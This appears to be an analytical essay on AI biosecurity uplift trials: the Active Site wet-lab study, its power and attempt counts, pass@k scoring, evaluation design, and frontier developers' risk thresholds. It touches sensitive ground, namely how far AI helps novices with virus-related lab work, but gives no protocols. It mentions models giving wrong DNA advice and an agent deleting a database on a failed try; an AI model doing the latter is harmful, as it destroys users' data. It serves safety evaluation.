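Virologists made the least accurate predictions of both groups' success rates, perhaps because people who do a task every day forget how hard it was at first. But they expected the smallest proportional benefit from AI, and the ratio their predictions implied, 1.3, was about the same as the statistical model's estimate for the core tasks. With only 17 virologists, this may be a coincidence. It does show that someone can be badly wrong about how many novices will succeed and still be roughly right about how much an assistant will help them.

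Most forecasters who answered a second survey after learning the trial's result did not lower their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Among the 65 respondents, 26 lowered it, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast for the AI group in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models was only 7%.

### Why the trial could have missed an effect

The low success rates that surprised forecasters also greatly reduced the trial's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 90% power by assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would probably have detected a difference that large.

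With the control arm's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success in the AI group to about 12%. Even if AI had tripled the odds, raising success to about 17%, the trial would have missed the effect more than a quarter of the time.

Different outcomes for a few participants could also have reversed the main result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that few people complete the whole sequence because it requires success at every core task, so one or two lucky participants can change the comparison. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8% and the risk ratio to about 1.2.

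The AI group's largest advantage was in cell culture, and cloning was the only task on which it did worse. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that AI would help most with cloning, raising success from 58.5% to 85.5%, and hardly at all with cell culture, raising it from 53% to 58%. The cloning result needed an explanation because much of that task takes place at a computer, where a language model should be most useful.

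### How many times people tried

One candidate is that people made too few attempts at cloning for an assistant to help them learn from their failures. The number of attempts that people needed to succeed varied a great deal between tasks:

| Task | Days available | Successes, control arm | Successes, with AI | Median attempts, control arm | Median attempts, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 53 | 59 | 63 | 8 | 5 |
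| Cell culture | 53 | 42 | 53 | 4 | 3 |
| Molecular cloning | 44 | 14 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Virus production | 39 | 9 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| RNA measurement | 23 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The trial's results seem at first to fit the hypothesis. In pipetting and cell culture, participants who succeeded had usually failed several times first, and those with AI needed fewer attempts. The AI group was also faster at cell culture, with half succeeding by day 31, compared with day 45 for the control group. In the other three tasks, participants who succeeded had typically failed only once, so an assistant would have had only one failure to explain. The groups did not differ significantly in success, speed or number of attempts on any of those three tasks.

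The pipetting results are also close to what we would expect from the soldering examples, since people can repeat the task quickly. About four in five people in each group eventually succeeded, and the AI group's main advantage was needing fewer attempts (five rather than eight). But Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of attempts for any task except cell culture, so this gap may be partly luck.

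The risk ratios show the opposite pattern. They were highest in virus production and RNA measurement, where people made few attempts, and close to 1 in pipetting, where they made many. An assistant that helped mainly by giving good advice beforehand would produce this pattern. But the ratios for virus production and RNA measurement are based on 23 and 13 total successes, respectively, so they are weak evidence. The lack of a significant difference is equally weak evidence that AI made no difference to these tasks.

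A more serious problem is that the attempt counts include only people who succeeded. Someone who failed at cloning six times and then ran out of time does not affect the median. When time is short, only people who succeed quickly appear in the count, so the median stays low whatever the assistant does.

In the soldering example, 66% of the beginners with prior advice succeed within three attempts, compared with 27% of those without it. But the median number of attempts among those who succeed is two in both groups. Equal medians in the last three tasks could therefore reflect a large benefit, no benefit or even some harm.

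Selection also affects the cell culture comparison. The AI group had 11 more successes than the control arm, and some of these people might have failed without help, so the medians compare somewhat different kinds of people. If the additional successes came from weaker participants who needed more attempts, the saving for any one person could be larger than the difference between the medians.

Fewer attempts in the AI group don't necessarily mean that its members learned more from failing. If the chance of success stayed the same on every pipetting attempt, at about 9% without AI and 14% with it, the median number of attempts would be eight and five, respectively. Better advice before the first attempt could produce that difference, even if the assistant never diagnosed a failure. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing whether the AI group improved faster from one attempt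 to the next.

The meaning of "attempt" is slightly uncertain. Participants could submit several samples at once, and staff scored each one separately. If two samples from the same batch counted as two attempts, the participant could not have applied a lesson from the first to the second. Participants who threw away dead cells without submitting them had also failed, but those failures may not have been counted as attempts.

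### Tasks that opened at different times

The order of the tasks makes them even harder to compare. Participants had to reach a basic standard at pipetting, or spend ten days trying, before they could move on. RNA measurement did not open until the 23rd session, leaving 17 sessions for it. A low number of attempts at that task may reflect the late start more than how much each failure set participants back.

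Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so an advantage in the first task carried over to the second. Of those who succeeded at cell culture, 14 of 53 with AI went on to produce the virus (26%), compared with 9 of 42 in the control arm (21%). That ratio is about 1.2, while the ratio among all participants was 1.54. Roughly half of AI's apparent benefit in virus production could therefore have come from getting more people through cell culture. The smaller ratio isn't a fair test of AI's effect either, because the people who passed cell culture were no longer a random selection from each group.

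Participants also chose how to divide their time. Someone who was doing well at cell culture might have put off cloning, while someone whose cells kept dying might have turned to cloning early. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these choices from those of task difficulty or AI. They also didn't vary the consequences of a failed attempt while keeping everything else the same. The trial is therefore consistent with the hypothesis that assistance helps more when people can fail often, but it can't confirm it.

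### How people used the models

The AI group sent the models an average of 23 messages a day, but both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. A video can show how quickly to tilt a dish or what healthy cells look like, which a chatbot would have to describe. If the most useful help was available to both groups, that would reduce the difference between them.

Participants in the Active Site trial who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture, but the estimate is imprecise enough to allow for a real benefit. The UK AI Security Institute did find a link between heavier use and success. People chose how much to use the models in both studies, so other differences between heavier and lighter users may have affected the results.

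About 40% of the AI group apparently never uploaded an image, though the true share may be smaller because the figure leaves out images sent to Claude. The lack of images may have limited how well the models could diagnose a failure. METR (2026), in an article by one of the trial's senior authors, points out that such a trial measures a model's ability combined with people's skill at using it. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to get good help. But those who uploaded more images did no better at cell culture, so telling participants to send photographs might not have changed much.

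Only nonverbal reasoning predicted success at cell culture. Most participants took a test of it, made up of abstract visual puzzles, at the end of the trial. Previous experience in biology did not predict success, though hardly any participants had much. People who are good at such puzzles may also be good at working out why an experiment failed, or they may be better at planning. AI did not seem to help people with low scores more than people with high ones.

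Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with the AI models became less convinced that AI was helping them, while those without them became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI group's disappointment probably had more to do with the models than with the difficulty of the work.

### Wrong choices made at a computer

The disappointment was partly justified. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, published an analysis of what had gone wrong in the cloning task. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose suitable pieces of DNA from a collection and a method of joining them. They could do this entirely at a computer, and carefully comparing the available sequences would have shown which choices could work.

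In the original analysis, most of the AI group appeared to have requested the correct materials (56 of the 60 people who requested any). Only 12 people in the group completed the task, so a lack of practical skill seemed to have stopped most of the others.

But many of them had requested several pieces of DNA, of which the correct ones were only a part. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' laboratory notebooks to find out what each person had actually used in their last attempt. Of the 77 people in the AI group:

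| Outcome on the cloning task | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used an unsuitable combination of DNA in the last attempt | 27 |
| Chose suitable DNA but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a workable plan in their final attempt. Of the 48 who requested materials and failed, 31 followed a plan that could not have worked even if they had carried it out skilfully.

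Of the 29 people who had a correct plan, 12 succeeded, a success rate of 41% for the practical work. The rate would have been 21% if the same 12 successes had come from 56 people with a correct plan. The 41% figure is probably too high an estimate for everyone else, because people who choose correctly at a computer may also be more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues also note that the others might have made a practical mistake even with the right plan. Still, manual skill was clearly a smaller obstacle than the original figures suggested.

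Seventeen people in the AI group had a workable plan and still failed, and correct advice about the choice of DNA would not have helped them. If all 60 people in the group who requested materials had started with a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, the group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12. Its success rate would have been 32%, compared with 18% in the control arm. This would have been a substantial uplift, but about two thirds of the people with AI would still not have finished.

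The chat transcripts link many of the wrong plans to the models. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended unsuitable materials. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control arm did, but the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates.

Bad advice can explain why AI did not help with cloning, but the control arm did about as well using websites and videos without AI, and many of its members presumably made mistakes of their own. The trial therefore shows that the models failed to provide the advantage the organisers had expected, but it doesn't show that they did more harm than good.

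Models from 2026 avoid several of these mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues found that these models are also less sensitive to badly worded questions, which matters for beginners who don't know what information to include. A repeat of the trial could well find more uplift. Forecasters made their 7% prediction for a 2026 repeat before this analysis appeared.

Nobody can tell from the transcripts how much more novices could achieve in practice, because answers that look better at a computer may still fail in the lab. Companies often test only the computer work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans with a model's help. The company did not test whether the plans would work, and says its wet-lab trials are at an early stage.

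### Why repeated failure did not expose the mistakes

Participants could repeat the cloning task for about six weeks and, in principle, learn from each failure that their plan was wrong. It is therefore surprising that so many ended with an unworkable plan.

The failures were probably hard to diagnose. An experiment can fail because the plan was impossible or because someone carried out a good plan badly, and a beginner may see much the same result either way. People who know they are inexperienced have reason to blame their technique, so they may repeat an impossible plan more carefully instead of changing it.

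Someone who keeps following an unworkable plan needs information that changes the plan, which another free set of materials doesn't provide. Extra attempts don't help them, just as they don't help a solderer who keeps misreading the diagram.

The AI group could have asked the models what went wrong, but these were the same models that had recommended the wrong materials, and they were poor at the sequence analysis that would have revealed the mistake. Participants could consult models from three companies, and disagreement between them might have exposed some errors, but Zhang and colleagues found that novices often don't know what to make of conflicting answers.

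Participants may also have trusted the models' advice too much to question it. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment in which access to AI advice reduced the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, while accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. People who have stopped saying "I don't know" have less reason to check an answer. Participants' falling opinion of the models suggests that failed experiments restored some of that doubt, but they may have distrusted the models in general without knowing which particular answer to reject.

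Another possibility is that AI made people less persistent. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people, mainly on arithmetic and reading. After about ten minutes of AI assistance, people who lost access to it performed worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. The Active Site participants with AI kept it throughout, and they started more tasks and got further through them than those without it. Lost persistence therefore seems a weaker explanation than bad advice, though nobody has tested it directly.

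Some participants may have abandoned a workable plan after making a practical mistake, which would be a version of the hot stove effect. Rodriguez and colleagues classified each person by their last attempt, so these participants would count as having chosen the wrong plan. The classification can't show how often this happened.

Lack of time probably made these problems worse. Jia and colleagues estimate that eight weeks may be too short to learn to recognise even common failures. Participants got results a day or more after each attempt and had four other tasks to fit into their sessions, so they could not test one possible cause after another as a programmer would.

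The beginners could also have found this mistake before using any materials, because the DNA was chosen at a computer and someone could have checked the choice there. Thomke's chip designers could similarly find errors in simulation before paying a factory. Although the beginners had unlimited attempts at the bench, they could have learned most of what they needed from a failed plan by checking it on the computer. A model that could do the analysis correctly would have prevented the failure, and one that merely prompted them to check the plan before repeating it might have saved several weeks.

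## How evaluations can take the cost of failure into account

The written biology tests included no experiments, the Los Alamos study gave novices two attempts, and the Active Site trial let them try as many times as they could in eight weeks. The number of attempts allowed determines which kind of help a study can detect. A test without attempts measures how well people obtain and judge advice. A single attempt also shows whether they can carry out the advice, and further attempts show whether they can learn from failing. Two studies of the same assistant could therefore find very different uplift only because they allowed different numbers of attempts.

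A time limit controls the number of attempts less predictably than a fixed cap does, because an assistant can change how long each attempt takes. Suppose beginners have 20 days and a 10% chance of success at each attempt. Without help, an attempt takes five days, so they can make four and have a 34% chance of succeeding at least once. If an assistant shortens each attempt to four days, they can make five, and their chance rises to 41%, even though they are no better at the task.

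People also behave differently when they know they have only one attempt. Someone with a single circuit board will probably reread the instructions before soldering, while someone with a box of spares may start straight away. Researchers who want to know how people act when failure is expensive should therefore tell participants about the limit at the start.

### Scoring AI agents over several tries

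Researchers who test AI agents without a human user face the same choice. Chen, Tworek and colleagues popularised pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k tries succeeds, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), their paper on Codex. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced a stricter score, pass^k, in *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents on simulated customer service. It counts a task as solved only if all k tries succeed. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, then

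pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts (pass@3) and a 34% chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3), and a company could truthfully advertise either number.

Benchmarks average these scores over many tasks, so the averages also depend on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. Codex solved 28.8% of its programming problems with one try and 70.2% with 100 tries. If its chance of solving each problem had been 28.8%, it would have solved nearly all of them within 100 tries. Some problems must have been almost impossible for it, and extra tries helped mainly with the others.

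Pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k tries succeeds, suits a programmer who can run every candidate program and keep one that works. It is misleading when nobody can tell which try succeeded, as with the Los Alamos volunteers whose samples passed every check until the final laboratory test. Pass^k, which counts a task as solved only if all k tries succeed, suits an airline whose agent changes customers' bookings and needs to get every one right. In the 2024 tests, the best agents solved fewer than half of the tasks on average, and they solved fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks in all eight tries.

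Neither score accounts for the consequences of a failed try. An agent that succeeds on its third try gets full credit under pass@3, even if it deleted a database on the first. Evaluators could report the damage from failed tries alongside the score, as a trial with novices could report how much material the novices ruined.

### Choosing a task for novices

Romero-Severson and colleagues based their advice for laboratory studies on their experience at Los Alamos. They recommend a task that is safe, resolving, representative, segmented and objective, in that order of importance.

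"Resolving" here means that few or no people in the control arm can finish the task. If most of them can, an assistant has little room to improve on their results. But a task can also be too hard, as the Active Site trial's low success rates showed. Researchers need a task that people rarely finish alone but could plausibly finish with help, and they can't be sure they have found one until they have tested it on many volunteers.

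A representative task resembles what the person being modeled would do, with the equipment they would have. Romero-Severson and colleagues would rule out expensive software for a study of a lone beginner. The same reasoning applies to the number of attempts. A study of a beginner who could afford three kits should provide three, or at least report how many participants succeeded within three attempts.

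An objective result depends as little as possible on an observer's judgement. A measurement of how densely bacteria have grown is better than a note that someone got "a high yield". Observers should likewise record what participants typed or photographed, without guessing what they were thinking.

In a segmented task, people can attempt each part even if they failed the one before, so each participant provides much more information. Suppose a task has five parts, and an assistant raises the chance of passing each from 60% to 70%. The chance of completing all five in a row then rises from 8% to 17%. A trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If everyone attempted every part, and a person's results on different parts were unrelated, about 70 would be enough. The real reduction would be smaller, because a careful person tends to do well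 on several parts.

The example also shows that a modest benefit at each step can double the success rate for the whole task. Hong and colleagues favour step-by-step measures partly because the final success rate doesn't show how far the unsuccessful participants got. The intermediate goals they set before the trial came late in each task, so these goals could not distinguish someone who had made good early progress from someone who had made none. Their later analysis used 22 steps, but each still depended on the one before.

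Dividing a task into independent segments keeps an early failure from affecting later parts, because participants receive a good sample at the start of each one. It also makes the test less realistic, since nobody can lose a week's work to a mistake on the first day. A study could use segments to find out where an assistant helps, and a smaller number of complete attempts to measure how much time and material people lose when they fail.

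Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest making an ordinary task harder by limiting the time, leaving out some materials or mislabelling samples. A deliberate fault would test diagnosis well, because the researchers would know the cause and could check whether each participant found it. But an assistant good at spotting a mislabelled tube might still be poor at explaining why a beginner's cells keep dying.

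Their advice on sample size is less convincing. They argue that laboratory studies of uplift are too variable for conventional significance tests, and that researchers should instead collect detailed records of mistakes and of how people use the AI. Their rule of thumb for the minimum size of the AI group is one divided by the probability that the imagined user would give up after a failure. For a very determined user with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people, so that the study can observe successes that occur about 1% of the time.

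The rate at which people give up doesn't show how often they would succeed. If each person has a 1% chance of success, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including even one success, and raising that to 95% would take about 300 people. Detailed observation is still worthwhile in a small study, and at Los Alamos it revealed the confusion over the imaginary red button. But measuring how often AI makes the difference between failure and success requires a larger comparison.

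### Reporting the attempts

Some of the most useful improvements would cost very little, because researchers already collect much of the information. A report could include the following:

| Information | What readers could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The number of attempts allowed, and whether participants knew it | How freely people could experiment |
| The number each person made, including those who never succeeded | Whether people gave up, ran out of time or kept failing |
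| The success rate on the first attempt | How much advice helped before anyone had failed |
| The time and materials a failed attempt used up | How many attempts someone with a given budget could make |
| Who or what identified the cause of each failure | Whether the assistant, another person or a laboratory test provided the diagnosis |

The Los Alamos paper lists every participant's result for each day of each attempt, so readers can resolve its inconsistent totals. The Active Site trial's median attempt counts leave out everyone who never succeeded.

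Researchers could avoid this problem by plotting the share of all participants who had succeeded by their first attempt, their second, and so on. Hong and colleagues published such curves by day, but curves by attempt would show whether the gap between the groups opened at the first attempt, as we would expect if the advice beforehand was good, or widened after failures. These curves would need careful interpretation, because people who stop after two attempts may be less able than those who continue.

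Researchers would also have to define an attempt before the trial starts. Samples from the same batch should count as one attempt. Failures that people throw away should count too, and recording them may require a notebook or a camera over the bench.

Identifying who diagnosed a failure is harder because the participant and the assistant may both contribute. A participant may notice something odd, describe it to a chatbot, get five suggestions and confirm one with a test. A simple record of what the participant believed before asking, what the assistant suggested and what the participant changed next would usually show who contributed what. Without that record, a study can show that the participant used the assistant while recovering from a failure, but not that the assistant helped.

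### Varying the number of attempts

To test the hypothesis directly, researchers could randomly assign people to four groups, with or without an AI assistant and with one attempt or four. They would then compare how much the assistant helps people who get one attempt with how much it helps people who get four.

Such a trial needs more people than an ordinary one because it compares two differences, each with its own uncertainty. In the soldering example where the assistant only diagnoses failures, a trial would need about 80 people to detect the assistant's benefit at four attempts, but about 240 to show that the benefit depends on the number of attempts.

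Real effects are likely to be smaller. If an assistant raised success from 20% to 30% with one attempt and from 50% to 70% with four, the trial would need about 2,600 people, or 17 times as many as took part at Active Site. Researchers would also have to choose a measure in advance, because in this example the assistant's benefit grows from 10 to 20 percentage points with more attempts, while the risk ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.4.

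A wet-lab trial of that size is unrealistic, but a soldering trial might be feasible. Even if nobody succeeded early, 2,600 people divided evenly between the four groups would use 6,500 kits, costing $97,500 at $15 each. The participants' time would probably cost more than that. Researchers could reduce both costs by using short programming tasks and limiting how often people may run their code.

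Evaluations could also make failure expensive without limiting attempts. For example, each participant could start with a $40 bonus and lose $5 for every failed board. This would show whether an assistant encourages people to prepare more or to keep trying after a loss. A small deduction can't reproduce the fear of an explosion or the loss of a year's savings, but it would separate the effect of the price of failing from the effect of the task's difficulty, which the existing trials can't do.

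The results of a soldering trial might not apply to biology, where failures are slower and harder to interpret. But if extra attempts didn't change how much an assistant helped, even in a well-designed trial, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. If they did, researchers would have a much better reason to pay for a larger laboratory study.

### Patient users and expert users

Unlike a study of learning, a safety test may need to assume a patient user with plenty of money, who could keep going after failures that would stop most beginners. If a company gave participants only one or two attempts, it might conclude that a model was safe when the participants had simply run out of chances. Brent and McKelvey's warning about a false sense of security would apply to that conclusion.

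This is a good reason to include many attempts in a safety test, although even an eight-week trial may include too few. Someone with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure would fail 100 times, on average, before quitting. No participant in the Active Site trial could have failed at cell culture that often. Researchers could partly make up for having too few attempts by measuring how quickly people improve, but predicting the result of the hundredth attempt from the first five would require a lot of guesswork.

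The cost of failure still matters for a wealthy user, because it is easier to pay for new materials than for a correct diagnosis of what went wrong. A test that assumes a patient user should measure time and spending as well as success, since almost everyone may succeed eventually with or without AI.

Some biosecurity researchers object that novices are the wrong people to study. Experts can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer, so they should benefit from a better model sooner. By the time a trial detects uplift in novices, people with some training may have been benefiting for a year or more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also suggests that people with university training in biology may gain more than novices.

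Others reply that novices far outnumber experts, so even a small increase in the share of novices who succeed could add more people than a larger increase among experts. Experts may also have less to gain, since they can already do much of the work. In a 2024 test of GPT-4, OpenAI gave 50 biology experts and 50 students written questions about creating biological threats. Access to the model raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither increase was statistically significant, and participants did not have to carry out their answers, so the result is only weak evidence that experts benefit more.

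The hypothesis about failed attempts offers another reason to study both experts and novices. An expert may already have a good idea why an experiment failed, so each attempt teaches them more, with or without AI. An assistant might therefore save experts time on planning and help novices more with interpreting failures. Or it might help experts more with both, because they notice the details that a useful diagnosis requires. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a trial that recorded each group's attempts separately.

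Experts are harder to compare with each other than novices are, since one may have three years' experience of a technique and another 20. An evaluation could instead have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. This design suits experts better than novices, who may learn so much from failing at the first task that they do better at the second whether or not they have AI. The two tasks would still need to be similarly difficult, and even experts might learn something from the first that helps with the second.

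### Keeping trials useful as models change

Luca Righetti, one of the Active Site trial's senior authors, wrote in a February 2026 article for METR that four leading AI models came out while the trial was running. A company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so it can't wait for an eight-week trial of each one. Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months and using their results to check whether quicker tests accurately reflect what people can do.

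Righetti says that the trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million in total for two well-known sets of biology questions. Most of the trial's costs are fixed, so testing an extra model on people who have already joined is comparatively inexpensive. He considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year of full-time work. He helped run the trial and would like to see more, so he may be inclined to think they are worth the expense.

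Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly want several organisations to share the cost of a large study, find out exactly where AI helps people, and turn those moments into tests for new models. For example, researchers could save a novice's description and photographs of a failed experiment and ask each new model to explain the failure. This would be a quick way to compare how well models diagnose failures. It wouldn't show whether models had become better at persuading the novice to look at the right thing, because the photographs would already exist.

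Some of a trial's findings should also remain useful after the models it tested are out of date. How long a failed cell culture takes and how often people without AI succeed depend more on the task and the participants than on the latest model. Righetti notes that researchers had disagreed widely about novices' success rates before the trial established a baseline. A later study could use these findings to choose its sample size, but it would still need its own control arm because participants and online resources change.

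Righetti also warns that trials may understate how much a model can help people outside them, because users may get better at asking for help and other companies may later build tools that make it easier to use. Trials may also overstate this help, because participants get free materials and a ready-made laboratory. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows which error is larger, and recommends considering trials alongside other evidence. Forecasts made before a trial also help, because people can compare them with the result to judge how far to change their minds.

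Waiting for the next trial is safest when a company can change its decision. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, the company can strengthen the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Righetti therefore limits his proposal to releases that companies can meaningfully reverse and for which the risk in the months between trials is tolerable. He also wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

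A real beginner, unlike Active Site's participants, could ask a stranger for help. A more realistic trial could give both groups every ordinary means of communication and still vary only their access to AI. But if strangers diagnosed many of the failures, the trial would need far more participants to detect what the AI had added, and its organisers would have less control over safety.

Publishing everything would be unwise for some tasks. A detailed account of where novices go wrong in work related to dangerous biology could help someone avoid those mistakes. Hong and colleagues' advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the ethical risks before authorising publication. Researchers could usually publish the number of attempts and the days lost to failure, because those totals reveal little about how to do the work. Researchers studying soldering could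 publish the mistakes as well.

### What AI companies look for

The largest AI companies have written frameworks for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has separate thresholds for known and new chemical or biological weapons. The threshold for known weapons concerns significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The threshold for new weapons concerns help to a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Such a team could continue through many more failures than a recent graduate working alone, so evidence about one is of little use for judging the other.

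OpenAI's threshold for known threats also refers to novices. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes it as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to anyone with a basic relevant technical background, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The fixed date helps keep the comparison from becoming easier as older AI models spread. But OpenAI's "novice" could have spent several terms in a teaching laboratory, while Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of practice in the relevant techniques. A trial with complete beginners could therefore understate how much a model helps the people OpenAI has in mind.

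Google DeepMind followed Anthropic with a broadly similar framework, according to Anthropic (2026). The September 2025 version refers to uplift for actors with low to medium resources. A person's resources are a better guide than their education to how many times they can fail and try again, but they don't indicate whether the person can work out what went wrong.

Companies have tended to add safeguards without waiting for proof that novices can do the practical work. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's safety document for a model released in 2025, says the company treated the model as having reached its threshold despite lacking "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic has also taken a precautionary approach. It says its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, although these results don't show that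 the risk is high. It supported a wet-lab trial to get better evidence, but describes the results as ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

This caution is reasonable for a company that has to decide quickly, and it lets protection go ahead even when a trial's results are uncertain. But, as Anthropic acknowledges, uncertainty about what its models can do makes it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. A trial that clearly measured success over repeated attempts could help persuade them, even if it came too late to affect the release of any one model.

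Anthropic's tests mostly involve planning. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the processes it studies as "prone to failure". It lists several automated tests, as well as tests in which experts and non-experts develop scenarios with the model. None of the tests in the card's summary table requires a novice to work at a laboratory bench. Anthropic also says it may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

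Experts rate the scenarios on two scales. One measures how much the model helped, from zero (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to four (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The other measures feasibility, and its top score means a motivated expert could carry out the plan without significant changes. Neither scale measures how many failed attempts the expert would need, and a beginner might still fail at a plan an expert could follow. A small group of raters can also disagree widely. Two of the chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a zero.

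One of Anthropic's exercises addresses Righetti's worry that people may not know how to get the most from a model. It paired five biologists with specialists in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary disease. The pairing removes some of the effect of poor questions, but the teams only produced plans and ran no experiments they could learn from.

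*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the system card, agrees that the model probably falls short of Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, but criticises the small number of experts and the lack of independent checks. It also estimates that people had two to ten times the model's resources in one test of biological design. People had up to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a limit on how much text it could process. The reviewers recommend publishing how the model's score changes as that limit rises. A chart of novices' success by attempt would provide the same kind of information about people.
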